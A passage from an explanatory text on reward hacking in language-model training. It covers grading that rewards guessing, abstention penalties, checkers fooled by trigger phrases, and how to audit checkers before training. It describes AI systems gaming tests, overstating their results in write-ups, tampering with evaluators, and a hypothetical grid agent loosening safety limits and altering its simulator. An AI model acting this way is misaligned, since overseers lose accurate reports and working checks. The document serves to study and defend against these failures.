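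A model that misjudges 10 percent of the statements will therefore produce falsehoods at least about 20 percent of the time. For facts with no pattern to learn, the minimum error rate depends on how often each fact appears. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the training text contains no errors. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would have a very high loss.

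The later version of this work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, in *Nature*), contrasts such one-off details with recurring patterns such as grammar, which do not force errors. This explains well why a model's style is much more reliable than its facts.

The loss also scores each token separately, given the human-written text before it. When the model generates text, it continues from its own words, so an early mistake can lead to others. A false report that the tests passed may differ from a true report by a single token, and that difference barely changes the loss when averaged over hundreds of tokens.

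### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual grading discourages it. Most tests give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 20 percent chance of being right scores 0.2 on average, so a model never loses points by guessing, however unsure it is. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. SWE-bench, the source of the bug-repair benchmark, was among the nine.

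The argument is about developers who tune models to do well on benchmarks, but the same arithmetic applies when the grade is the reward. Suppose a model attempts a question four times, producing one right guess, two wrong guesses and one "I don't know". The scores are 1, 0, 0, 0. The GRPO advantages are +1.73 for the lucky guess and −0.58 for each of the others, so training discourages the honest output exactly as much as the false ones.

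Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers, with the rule stated in the question. The designer picks a confidence threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75, and 9 for 0.9. (The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2 for 0.75.) With a threshold of 0.5, the 20 percent guess is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so not answering is better.

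In the group of four, a threshold of 0.75 changes the scores to 1, −3, −3, 0 and the advantages to +1.26, −0.98, −0.98, +0.70. Training now encourages "I don't know", though it still encourages the lucky guess more. The average advantage of the three guesses is −0.23, so over many groups the model learns to stop guessing on such questions.

### Objections to the penalty

A model can score well by refusing every question, which makes it useless. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a refusal scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −3, the penalty that corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.75. A model that is right 60 percent of the time then averages 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answers everything, and 0 if it answers nothing. The best policy would answer only the questions it is sure of, but a model that can't tell which those are does better by refusing them all. *Abstention Is Not Threshold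 Compliance* (Moon, 2026) cites work by Che and colleagues in which reinforcement learning with an option to abstain led to always abstaining. Once every output in a group is a refusal, the rewards are all equal and GRPO gets no learning signal from that group.

An unreliable checker also weakens the penalty. Suppose the confidence threshold is 0.5, so that a wrong answer should lose 1 point, but the checker accepts a third of wrong answers, about the share that a language model acting as judge accepted on MATH-500. A wrong answer then earns +1 a third of the time and −1 otherwise, an average loss of a third of a point. Answering becomes worthwhile at 25 percent confidence instead of 50.

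Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their scheme treats every error alike, although a wrong drug dose is worse than a wrong birthday. It suits questions with one factual answer better than a request for a biography, which may contain ten true statements and one false one. It also allows only one way to express doubt, whereas a person might hedge, leave out a detail or ask a question. They concede that the penalty would ideally reflect the harm a mistake does, but think this impractical because the harm depends on the application. They argue that developers can at least agree on a stated threshold, even an arbitrary one.

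### Whether models follow a stated threshold

The proposal assumes that a model told the rule will follow it. In the case study that Kalai and colleagues added in 2026, four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75 and 90 percent, all four would have scored higher by declining every question. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the model was 80 percent confident, it should have answered under the rule at any threshold below 80 percent, but it declined half the time at a threshold of about 46 percent.

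Moon tested smaller models more thoroughly, using 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, the models declined 20 percent of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised this to 91 percent. The models were responding to the option to abstain and ignoring the threshold, so the higher rate only looks like a success. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points.

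Without the line, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less. For one version, up to 40 percent of questions received inconsistent decisions, such as declining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one. Moon also told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be right, so they needed no self-knowledge and only had to compare two numbers. They scored 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

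A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert the probability of "yes" into a confidence, and released the answer only if this confidence exceeded the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this clearly beat the "I abstain" line. At 0.75 the advantage was uncertain, and it disappeared when the questions used for the conversion came from a different collection.

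Mohamadi and colleagues, whose work Moon summarises, trained a separate model for each penalty, and at high penalties these models beat an outside threshold. A single model trained to read the penalty from its prompt responded only weakly to it. The penalty therefore seems to work better as a fixed part of the reward than as an instruction. The bug-repair designer could pick a threshold, give 0 for a plain statement that the model couldn't find a fix, and deduct points for a patch that fails.

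### People as checkers

Tests and answer keys reward only what they measure, and human judges have a similar limit because they see only part of what a model did. *Learning from human preferences* (OpenAI, 2017) describes how researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which was closer to the goal. One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The viewers couldn't judge depth from a single camera, so the researchers had to add visual cues to the scene.

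Some of the robot's early movements happened to look like a grasp, viewers preferred those clips, and training made such movements more common. The robot need not have meant to deceive anyone.

Written answers can also score well because of how they sound. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, and that a reward model trained on their ratings learns the same preference. A plausible made-up answer can then score higher than one that admits ignorance.

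In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect directly on people. Volunteers had a few minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or solved a programming problem. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the models were no better at the tasks but were better at convincing the volunteers. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percent on the reading questions and 18.3 percent on the programs.

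Researchers dispute how far this result generalises. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* (2025) re-examines the code and reports serious bugs that made the training set-up unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. With the bugs fixed in one of the experiments, it finds no evidence for the original claim. The original study is therefore better evidence that people under time pressure accept persuasive errors than that ordinary feedback training makes models persuasive.

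### Work that passes the tests

Software offers a cleaner comparison, because an automatic checker and the people who maintain the code can judge the same patch. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked open-source maintainers to review AI-written patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. Maintainers decide which changes enter a project, and they would have rejected roughly half of these patches, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their own decisions.

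A rejected patch isn't always useless. Some need only an hour's tidying, and a human programmer would normally get comments and a chance to revise, but the models got neither. The models were also from mid-2024 to late 2025. Still, half is a large gap, and it appeared without any tampering with the tests. For the bug-repair designer, a pass rate of 60 percent could mean a usable rate of about 30 percent.

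The gap can be wider when the output is a written account of the work. Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports that, after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Epoch AI measured the methods itself and found that both models' write-ups overstated their results. A checker that read only the write-ups would have given both models too much credit.

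Epoch AI tested finished models and did not control their training, so its study doesn't show that a reward caused the overstatement. But we would expect overstatement from any reward that depends on how the work is described. Such a reward rises when the work improves, and also when poor work is described more favourably, which is usually easier.

### Solved problems and mathematical understanding

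In September 2026, mathematicians argued publicly about a proxy in their own field. AI systems had begun to solve famous open problems, and OpenAI announced a solution to one of the hardest, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that 25 winners of the Fields Medal signed a declaration that same week against AI companies' race to solve such problems. More than 7,200 people had added their names by 16 September.

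In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 signatories call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Terence Tao, one of the signatories, posted the text on his blog. The proxy used to work, they argue, because a famous problem could not be solved by any known method, so whoever solved it had almost certainly found a new idea. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the idea until it was fit for a textbook. A company that releases solutions in a rush gets credit for solving the problems, and the signatories fear that the discussion and simplification will not follow. They also point out that students develop their skills by working on problems, which makes an unsolved problem valuable in itself.

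Tao had described the missing steps that July at the International Congress of Mathematicians. According to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, he said that AI was already good at producing and checking proofs, but that it might produce a 100,000-line proof that nobody understands, not even the person who wrote the prompt. Tao considers a result successful when others value and use it, and fully successful when it reaches the textbooks that engineers and physicists learn from.

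In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), Tim Gowers, another Fields medallist, agrees that people learn from problems even when they fail to solve them. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and what he discovered along the way helped him years later. But he rejects the claim that understanding is everyone's primary goal. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, but others, including Gowers, seek understanding mainly in order to solve problems, so for them a solved problem is a goal in itself rather than a proxy for understanding.

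Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) presents two other objections. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't fully digested, and the classification of finite simple groups, which are basic building blocks in algebra, is too long for any one person to absorb. Nguyen expects people to interpret machine proofs collectively too. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, accepts that understanding is the goal but blames mathematicians for the proxy, because universities and journals have rewarded the number of papers for decades. Doğan writes that it would be strange to blame machines for becoming efficient at producing them.

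A correct proof is useful, since the theorem is true and others can build on it. The signatories' strongest point is that when only people could solve hard problems, each solution was also evidence that someone had understood something new, and a machine's solution doesn't provide that evidence. Nguyen may be right that understanding will follow, but we can't tell from a count of solved problems whether it has. Doğan's complaint supports the signatories here, because a proxy that was already too crude for judging people gets worse when output becomes easy to produce. Gowers' objection is harder to answer with evidence, because it concerns what mathematics is for.

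### Checking a high score

The most direct check is a blind review by experts. The designer takes outputs from before and after training, adds some work by skilled people, removes the scores and any sign of who or what produced each item, and asks reviewers whether they would use it. Strict reviewers also reject good work, so without the human work for comparison, the designer can't tell a harsh reviewer from a bad model. Reviewers also need enough time and access to verify the claims in each item. For a patch, that means running the code, because a report alone can mislead them into thinking the patch works.

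Such reviews are expensive, so samples tend to be small. If reviewers find no useless outputs among 30, the true share could still be as high as 10 percent. Comparing the reward with the reviewers' opinion over time is often more informative than any single figure. If the reward keeps climbing while their opinion stays level or falls, the model is learning something that the reviewers don't value.

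Between reviews, the designer can track a held-out measure of the intended goal, one that is never used as the reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Zhang and colleagues in which gaps in the tests for programming problems inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. Accuracy on held-out tests changed by only 0.20, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought training was going well.

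The held-out measure has to make different mistakes from the reward, and adding more AI judges may not achieve this. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models, used as judges, made the same errors so often that together they were worth about two independent votes. For bug repair, a better choice would be tests written by someone who hasn't seen the training tests, or a count of the patches users later undo.

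The way the model produces its outputs should also match how people will use it. In the small format experiment, another version of the model was trained with a reward for the last number in its output. By that measure, with answers sampled at random, its accuracy rose from 0.265 to 0.325. But when the model always chose the most likely token and a separate AI judge scored the answers, accuracy fell from 0.460 to 0.320. Both the judge and the method of choosing tokens had changed, and the test had only 50 questions, so we can't say which result is closer to the truth, but a designer who had seen only one of them would have been far too confident.

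One way to test whether a checker is responding to an output's wording is to have another model rewrite the output in plain language, without changing its claims, and then score it again. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained against a checker that scored each step of its reasoning. When the researchers rephrased the model's responses, 43 percent of the gain in reward vanished. Since the rephrasing was meant to keep the steps the same, that part of the gain must have come largely from how the model worded them.

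Rephrasing can introduce mistakes, so the designer should also rephrase outputs from the untrained model and compare their drop in score with that of the trained model's outputs. With code, a program can rename the variables and change the layout. These changes shouldn't affect the test results, but they may reveal that a readability score depends on something trivial, such as the number of comments.

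Rewording a false claim doesn't reveal that it is false, and a checker that accepted the claim once may well accept it again. If the bug-repair model reports that it ran the full test suite, the designer has to check the command log to see whether the tests ran.

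## Predicting which gaps will be exploited

A designer would rather find a loophole before training than after. Suppose the bug-repair model can handle a bug in three ways, and we know the true value of each.

| Behaviour | True value | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest fix | 10 | 8 |
| Partial fix | 5 | 5 |
| Code that recognises the tests | 0 | 9 |

As long as the model writes only honest and partial fixes, the reward ranks them correctly, and a reviewer who checked a sample would find nothing wrong. This changes once the model can also write worthless code that recognises the tests. If an honest fix, two partial fixes and one piece of such code earn rewards of 8, 5, 5 and 9, their GRPO advantages are +0.70, −0.98, −0.98 and +1.26, so training reinforces the worthless code most strongly.

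### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave this situation an exact definition. Write $R(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$, and $V(\pi)$ for its expected true value. The reward is hackable over a set of policies if the set contains two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$R(\pi') > R(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad V(\pi') < V(\pi)$$

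A reward is hackable if switching from one policy in a set to another can raise the reward while lowering the true value. Whether a reward is hackable therefore depends on which policies are in the set. The bug-repair reward is unhackable when the set contains only the honest and partial fixes. Adding the code that recognises the tests makes it hackable.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves its main theorem for environments with finitely many states and actions. The theorem covers every policy that chooses its action from the current state, including policies that choose at random. Over this set, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable exactly when one of them is constant, meaning that every policy gets the same expected total, or when they are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order.

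There are so few exceptions because a policy can mix behaviours, and the reward has to rank the mixtures correctly too. If the code that recognises the tests is replaced with doing nothing, which has a value and a reward of 0, the reward ranks the three individual behaviours correctly. But a policy that writes an honest fix 60 percent of the time and otherwise does nothing has an average value of 6 and an average reward of 4.8. Always writing a partial fix has a value of 5 and a reward of 5, so the reward favours the worse policy. To remove every such disagreement, a partial fix would need a reward of exactly 4, half that of an honest fix, because it is worth half as much. The reward would then be 0.8 times the true value, which makes the two equivalent.

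The general proof uses the same idea. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward rises fastest in one direction. If that direction differs between the proxy and the true reward, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other.

Any reward can be hacked unless it is constant or equivalent to the goal. A constant reward provides no training signal, since every GRPO advantage is zero. An equivalent reward does provide one, but to write it the designer must already know how the goal ranks every policy.

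Skalse and colleagues also tried narrowing the set of policies. Keeping only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that rarely act at random, doesn't help. A finite set does help, because as long as two of its policies behave differently, some informative reward is unhackable without being equivalent to the true one.

One example is a cleaning robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. If the owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms, which the owner would prefer. A language model isn't limited to a short list of policies like the robot's, because training can change its token probabilities by any small amount.

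### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't show how likely exploitation is or how much harm it would do. The mixed policy above and the code that recognises the tests both make a reward hackable, but choosing the wrong policy loses 1 point in the first case and 10 in the second. A reward also counts as hackable if it underrates excellent behaviour. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward would underrate doing so.

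"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" acknowledges that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". It cites experiments in which Pan and colleagues deliberately built flawed rewards for nine settings, and the trained agents exploited the flaws in five. To predict exploitation, a designer needs to know how far performance on the intended goal could fall and which loopholes an agent could find during training.

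### Qualities that compete for resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies how much value can be lost when the reward leaves out part of the designer's goal. In its model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, and the designer always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point raising one attribute means lowering another. The reward covers only some of the attributes and always rises with them. The system keeps increasing the reward until it is as close to the maximum as it can get.

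If this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its lowest possible level. If such an attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it a little and spend the freed resources on a rewarded attribute. That would raise the reward, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a website that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose none can fall below zero, they start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, and the reward covers only the first two. Moving to 4, 4, 5.8 and 5.8 raises the true value from 16 to 19.6, close to the best possible total of 20. But the reward is highest at about 7.07, 7.07, 0 and 0, where the true value is only 14.1.

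Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition, which they call compactness, under which the loss can grow without limit. It means roughly that going far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or very bad state. The condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete reward of this kind, the true value falls below any chosen level once a missing attribute can fall far enough.

The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the lowest possible level of the missing attribute may not be very low. Suppose two attributes, $x$ and $y$, can't fall below zero and must satisfy $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The true value is $x + y$, but the reward is $x$, so the system ends with $x$ at about 4.25 and $y$ at 0. The true value falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the system starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 if it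 starts at (2, 2). Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether the reward does harm.

The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes any goal with a limit on how bad things can get, even though a proxy can still make things worse within that limit. If we compress the true value in Neth's example into the range 0 to 1 without changing how it ranks the outcomes, the condition fails, but the system still moves from (3, 3) to a worse state.

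Neth's alternative, Actual Balance, requires that some attribute missing from the reward is currently above its minimum, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. If both are true, maximising the reward eventually leaves the designer worse off than at the start. This condition is more useful because a designer can test it, for example by asking whether unreadable code would be worse than today's code, however many bugs the model fixed. If it would be, and training could push readability that low, the reward needs to cover readability.

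Both versions concern the long run and don't predict how soon the harm appears. They also depend on competition for resources. If the reward counts repairs per hour, training may discourage careful testing, because running the full test suite takes time that the model could spend on other bugs. A truthful sentence in the report uses no more resources than a false one, so this competition wouldn't lead training to remove it, though nothing in the reward protects it either. The model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assumes that more of a rewarded attribute can always increase the reward, so it fits a score for speed better than a pass-or-fail reward, which stops rising once all the tests pass.

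### Measuring a catastrophe

A reward that makes things slightly worse is a different problem from one that leads to disaster. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, November 2026) measures the difference with two reference points. Baseline value is what the designer would get without deploying the system. Orthogonal value is what the designer would get from a course of events unrelated to human preferences. (Formally, this is a random sequence of states that is independent of those preferences and whose probability distribution has the shortest possible description.) For a severity $\eta$ between 0 and 1, performance is catastrophic to that degree if

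$$V \le \eta\,V_{\text{orthogonal}} + (1-\eta)\,V_{\text{baseline}}$$

In a small grid world from the paper, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. With $\eta$ at 0.5, performance of 3.9 or below counts as catastrophic. A robot that knocks over a vase falls only slightly below the baseline. In the paper's more intuitive example, a player has spent a long time building a city in the computer game Minecraft, and replacing every block at random would undo all that work. A malicious system could do even worse, for instance by building a city the player finds horrifying, but the definition of catastrophe doesn't require malice.

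This measures harm but does not prove that harm will follow. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), by the same researchers, had argued for a stronger conclusion that March. It considers a very capable system that maximises a fixed reward based only on outcomes. Its theorem puts a lower bound on how much information about the designer's preferences the reward must contain to keep the result above a safety threshold. The bound grows as safe outcomes become rarer and as any particular outcome becomes harder to bring about, because the reward then has to identify many alternatives.

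In a hypothetical case, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since an agent acting at random would be unlikely to get even one change accepted.

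Nobody has measured the quantities that determine whether the required amount of information is out of reach. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 on a scale where the best outcome scores 1, the corresponding figure for an unrelated reward is 0.01, and a capable agent could bring about any given outcome one time in a million. The bound is then about 2.3 million bits, less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far larger, because describing a single outcome could take terabytes. The simplest version of the theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. They extend it to groups of similar outcomes, but say a fuller treatment of generalisation is still to come.

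### The highest point of an approximation

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the best-known statement of the general problem. The usual wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In a weak version of the law, pushing the measure further eventually stops helping, while in a strong version it does harm. Which version applies depends partly on how common extreme errors are.

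Terence Tao explained the mathematics behind a collection of AI anecdotes in an online comment. If one function approximates another well in typical cases, its maximum can still be somewhere completely different, because a few unusual cases can decide where the maximum lies. Tao's favourite anecdote was about a program that played generalised tic-tac-toe. It learned to send its moves in such a convoluted form that its opponent ran out of memory and crashed.

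Suppose there are 1,000 possible patches with true values between 0 and 10. The reward equals the true value for 999 of them, but one worthless patch earns 11. The average error is 0.011, and the reward would almost certainly look perfect in a small random sample, but a search for the highest reward would always pick the worthless patch.

A reward's worst error matters more than its average error. If a reward is never wrong by more than 1 point, the output it scores highest is at most 2 points worse than the best one, since the reward can overrate the first by at most 1 and underrate the second by at most 1. This holds even if the two outputs look nothing alike. A checker that usually works but sometimes accepts nonsense gives no such guarantee, even if its average error is small.

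Tao's remark is about finding the maximum, but training doesn't search every possible output. It samples some, reinforces those that score well and samples again. The worthless patch that earns 11 has no effect on training if the model never writes it.

### Errors that training can learn

The chance of a random error depends only on whether the output is correct, while the chance of a systematic error depends on a feature of the output, such as its format, its length or a keyword. A feature that makes the checker wrongly give a reward is called a trigger. A model can learn to produce a trigger, but it can't learn to control when a random error occurs.

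In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of error on arithmetic problems whose answers they knew. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, first with an exact checker and then with errors deliberately added to the checking. The main runs lasted 500 steps, and in each step the model made four attempts at each of 64 questions. The table shows the share of new questions that each of two models answered correctly on a single attempt.

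| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | OLMo3-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Exact | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

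Random errors lowered the final accuracy only a little. Rejecting a format had almost no lasting effect on these models, because they learned to avoid that format. Accepting wrong answers with a particular feature did far more damage, though how much depended on the feature.

When the trigger was "Certainly", the models learned to open with that word and then mostly reasoned correctly. But once nearly every output earned the reward, the reward gave them little to learn from, and accuracy stopped rising. When the trigger was "python", they learned to write something that looked like Python code, followed by a made-up result. They couldn't run the code, so the answers were wrong, but the checker accepted them all.

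The checker's error rate at the start of training doesn't predict which gaps the model will exploit. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted answers slightly above or below the right one with a checker that accepted errors on one side only. The one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers, but training with it gave worse results, especially for OLMo. This is probably because one-sided errors push the model steadily in one direction, while errors on both sides partly cancel.

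A model can still improve when the checker wrongly rejects nearly all of its answers. When the checker rejected all answers in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then rose, though later than usual. OLMo instead got past the checker by filling its answers with repeated English words, which confused the program that detected the language.

### Frequency and advantage

To explain why "python" was so much worse than "Certainly", Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average GRPO advantage of the outputs that contain it, calculated from the exact checker's scores. If two of four attempts are right, a phrase that appears only in those two has a conditional advantage of +1, and one that appears only in a wrong attempt has −1.

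They then picked 51 three-word phrases that each appeared in 5 to 15 percent of OLMo's outputs before training, and trained a separate model with each one as the trigger. Four of them show the pattern.

| Trigger | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
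| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The phrases with a positive advantage appear in sensible working, as in "add 740.756 to the result". Rewarding them spreads a harmless habit, and accuracy levels off. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model learned to keep repeating the prompt without answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage as "Reason step by" but was less than half as common, and the model learned to answer correctly without using it.

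Gupta and Joshi summarise the result as a rule: the loss of accuracy follows the trigger's conditional advantage multiplied by its initial frequency. The original paper names these as the two main factors but doesn't multiply them, and the four phrases don't fit a simple product. The product for "to the result" is about 0.033, twice that for "reason step by", but "reason step by" reduced accuracy far more. It is better to ask how often the model already produces the trigger and whether outputs containing it tend to be better or worse than the rest. A trigger is most dangerous when it is common and tends to appear in worse outputs.

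A trigger has no effect if the model never produces it. Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model that had already learned to follow instructions. The model never wrote "python" during training, and its accuracy rose as if the checker were exact. Length was hard to exploit for a similar reason. When the checker accepted any output within a certain range of lengths, the models usually hit that range too rarely to exploit it much, unless it was close to their normal length of about 300 tokens.

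How reliably the checker rewards a loophole also matters. When the checker accepted outputs containing "python" only half the time, the models stopped exploiting the trigger, and training went almost as well as with the exact checker. At 80 percent, learning was much slower but didn't fully collapse. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50 percent to a low conditional advantage, but the exact checker determines that quantity, so it doesn't change when the flawed checker errs less often. A simpler explanation is that a wrong answer with the trigger earns 0.5 on average, while trying to solve the sums earns more once the model gets over half of them right.

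These experiments used one kind of arithmetic and errors that the researchers planted. The main results held across three runs and with a 32-billion-parameter model, but real checkers can have many errors at once. Gupta and Joshi's survey suggests that unplanted flaws have similar effects. In one study, a language model acting as judge tended to accept answers that began like reasoning, and after training, 94.26 percent of the outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

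Flaws limited to a single task are less dangerous than those that can be exploited across many. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines false positives from a real set of software tests rather than errors added for an experiment. A missing test for leap years may let one bad patch through, but writing that patch again won't help with the next bug. Code that detects when it is being tested could pass the tests for many bugs, so training has far more chances to reinforce it.

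### Reward is not the optimization target

In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues against predicting exploitation by asking what a system that wanted reward would do. The training program uses reward to strengthen whatever inside the network produced the rewarded output, which doesn't necessarily make the policy want reward. The policy may end up with habits that earned reward during training, but no aim of earning it. On this view, we shouldn't assume that a trained system will try to seize control of its own reward, since training can't strengthen a behaviour that never occurs.

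The "python" experiments fit this account, since their results can be explained without assuming that a model knew about the flaw. Some early outputs happened to contain code, the checker accepted them, and training made code more common. The instruction-following model missed a guaranteed reward at every step because it never happened to write the trigger word. This doesn't settle what trained models aim for, though, because a model that aimed for reward would also have missed the trigger if it didn't know the trigger existed.

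Turner's argument limits what we may assume, but it doesn't rule out that some models come to pursue reward. A model that can read the test files or reason about how its work will be graded can also find a loophole without stumbling on it first. Even then, whether a model learns to exploit the loophole depends partly on luck. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which the model could overwrite the program that ran its tests. With reinforcement learning alone, the model learned to do so in only two of eight runs. By the end of a similar study by Wu and colleagues, the small model Phi-4-mini tampered with its evaluator in 99.9 percent of attempts and solved 1.2 percent of the problems.

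### Noise and irrelevant features

A reward unrelated to the goal can still be exploited, though not if it is pure noise, such as a coin toss that decides whether a patch passes.

Suppose a faulty checker passes every patch that starts with a comment and rejects all others. If good and bad patches are equally likely to start that way, the reward is as uninformative about quality as the coin toss, and Youden's index is 0 for both. But the comment is predictable, so the model can learn to write one every time. The reward then rises to its maximum while the repairs get no better. The format experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct was similar because its reward depended only on two tags.

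As an extreme example of a reward that contains no information about human preferences, Marklund and colleagues use a neural network with random parameters that scores camera images. The scores are arbitrary but fixed, so some arrangement of the world gets the highest one. A sufficiently capable robot could work out what that arrangement is and bring it about. If a new coin toss decided each score instead, the robot would have nothing to work towards.

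### Searching for loopholes before training

The designer can start by listing everything they care about that the reward doesn't score. For bug repair, the list includes readability, an honest report, the time taken, and changes to files that no test touches. For each item, the designer asks whether neglecting it would save effort or help to pass the tests. Copied code saves effort, so it goes near the top of the list.

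The next step is to submit worthless outputs to the checker. Empty, constant and copied outputs are a good start because they are easy to make and should always fail. Gupta and Joshi report that some language models used as judges have accepted a single colon as an answer. Across a set of such symbols and stock opening phrases, Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted an average of 80.6 percent of the answers, and OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0 percent.

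| Submission | What a pass would reveal |
|---|---|
| An empty patch | The tests don't detect the bug |
| The same comment added for every bug | The checker rewards the act of submitting |
| The bug report copied into a file | The checker responds to matching words |
| A correct patch for a different bug | The verdict doesn't depend on this bug |
| The correct repair with one condition reversed | No test covers that condition |
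| Code that returns the expected answers | A model can recognise the tests' inputs |

*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a method that starts from a known right answer and changes its meaning, for example by reversing a condition. If the checker still accepts the answer, the designer has found a false positive without anyone having to label outputs. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that found a mathematics checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more. Software can do some of this work. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* lists tools that generate unusual inputs to find what a checker wrongly accepts, and others that alternate between attacking a checker and repairing it until the known attacks fail.

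Finally, the designer estimates which of these loopholes the model would exploit in training. Egashira and colleagues sampled 9,216 outputs from the model before training, 16 for each of 576 questions. In a sample that size, a trigger that appears once in a thousand outputs should turn up about nine times. The designer counts how often each trigger appears, has a person judge whether the outputs with it are better or worse than the others, and checks whether it works on more than one bug. Common triggers that appear in worse outputs need fixing first.

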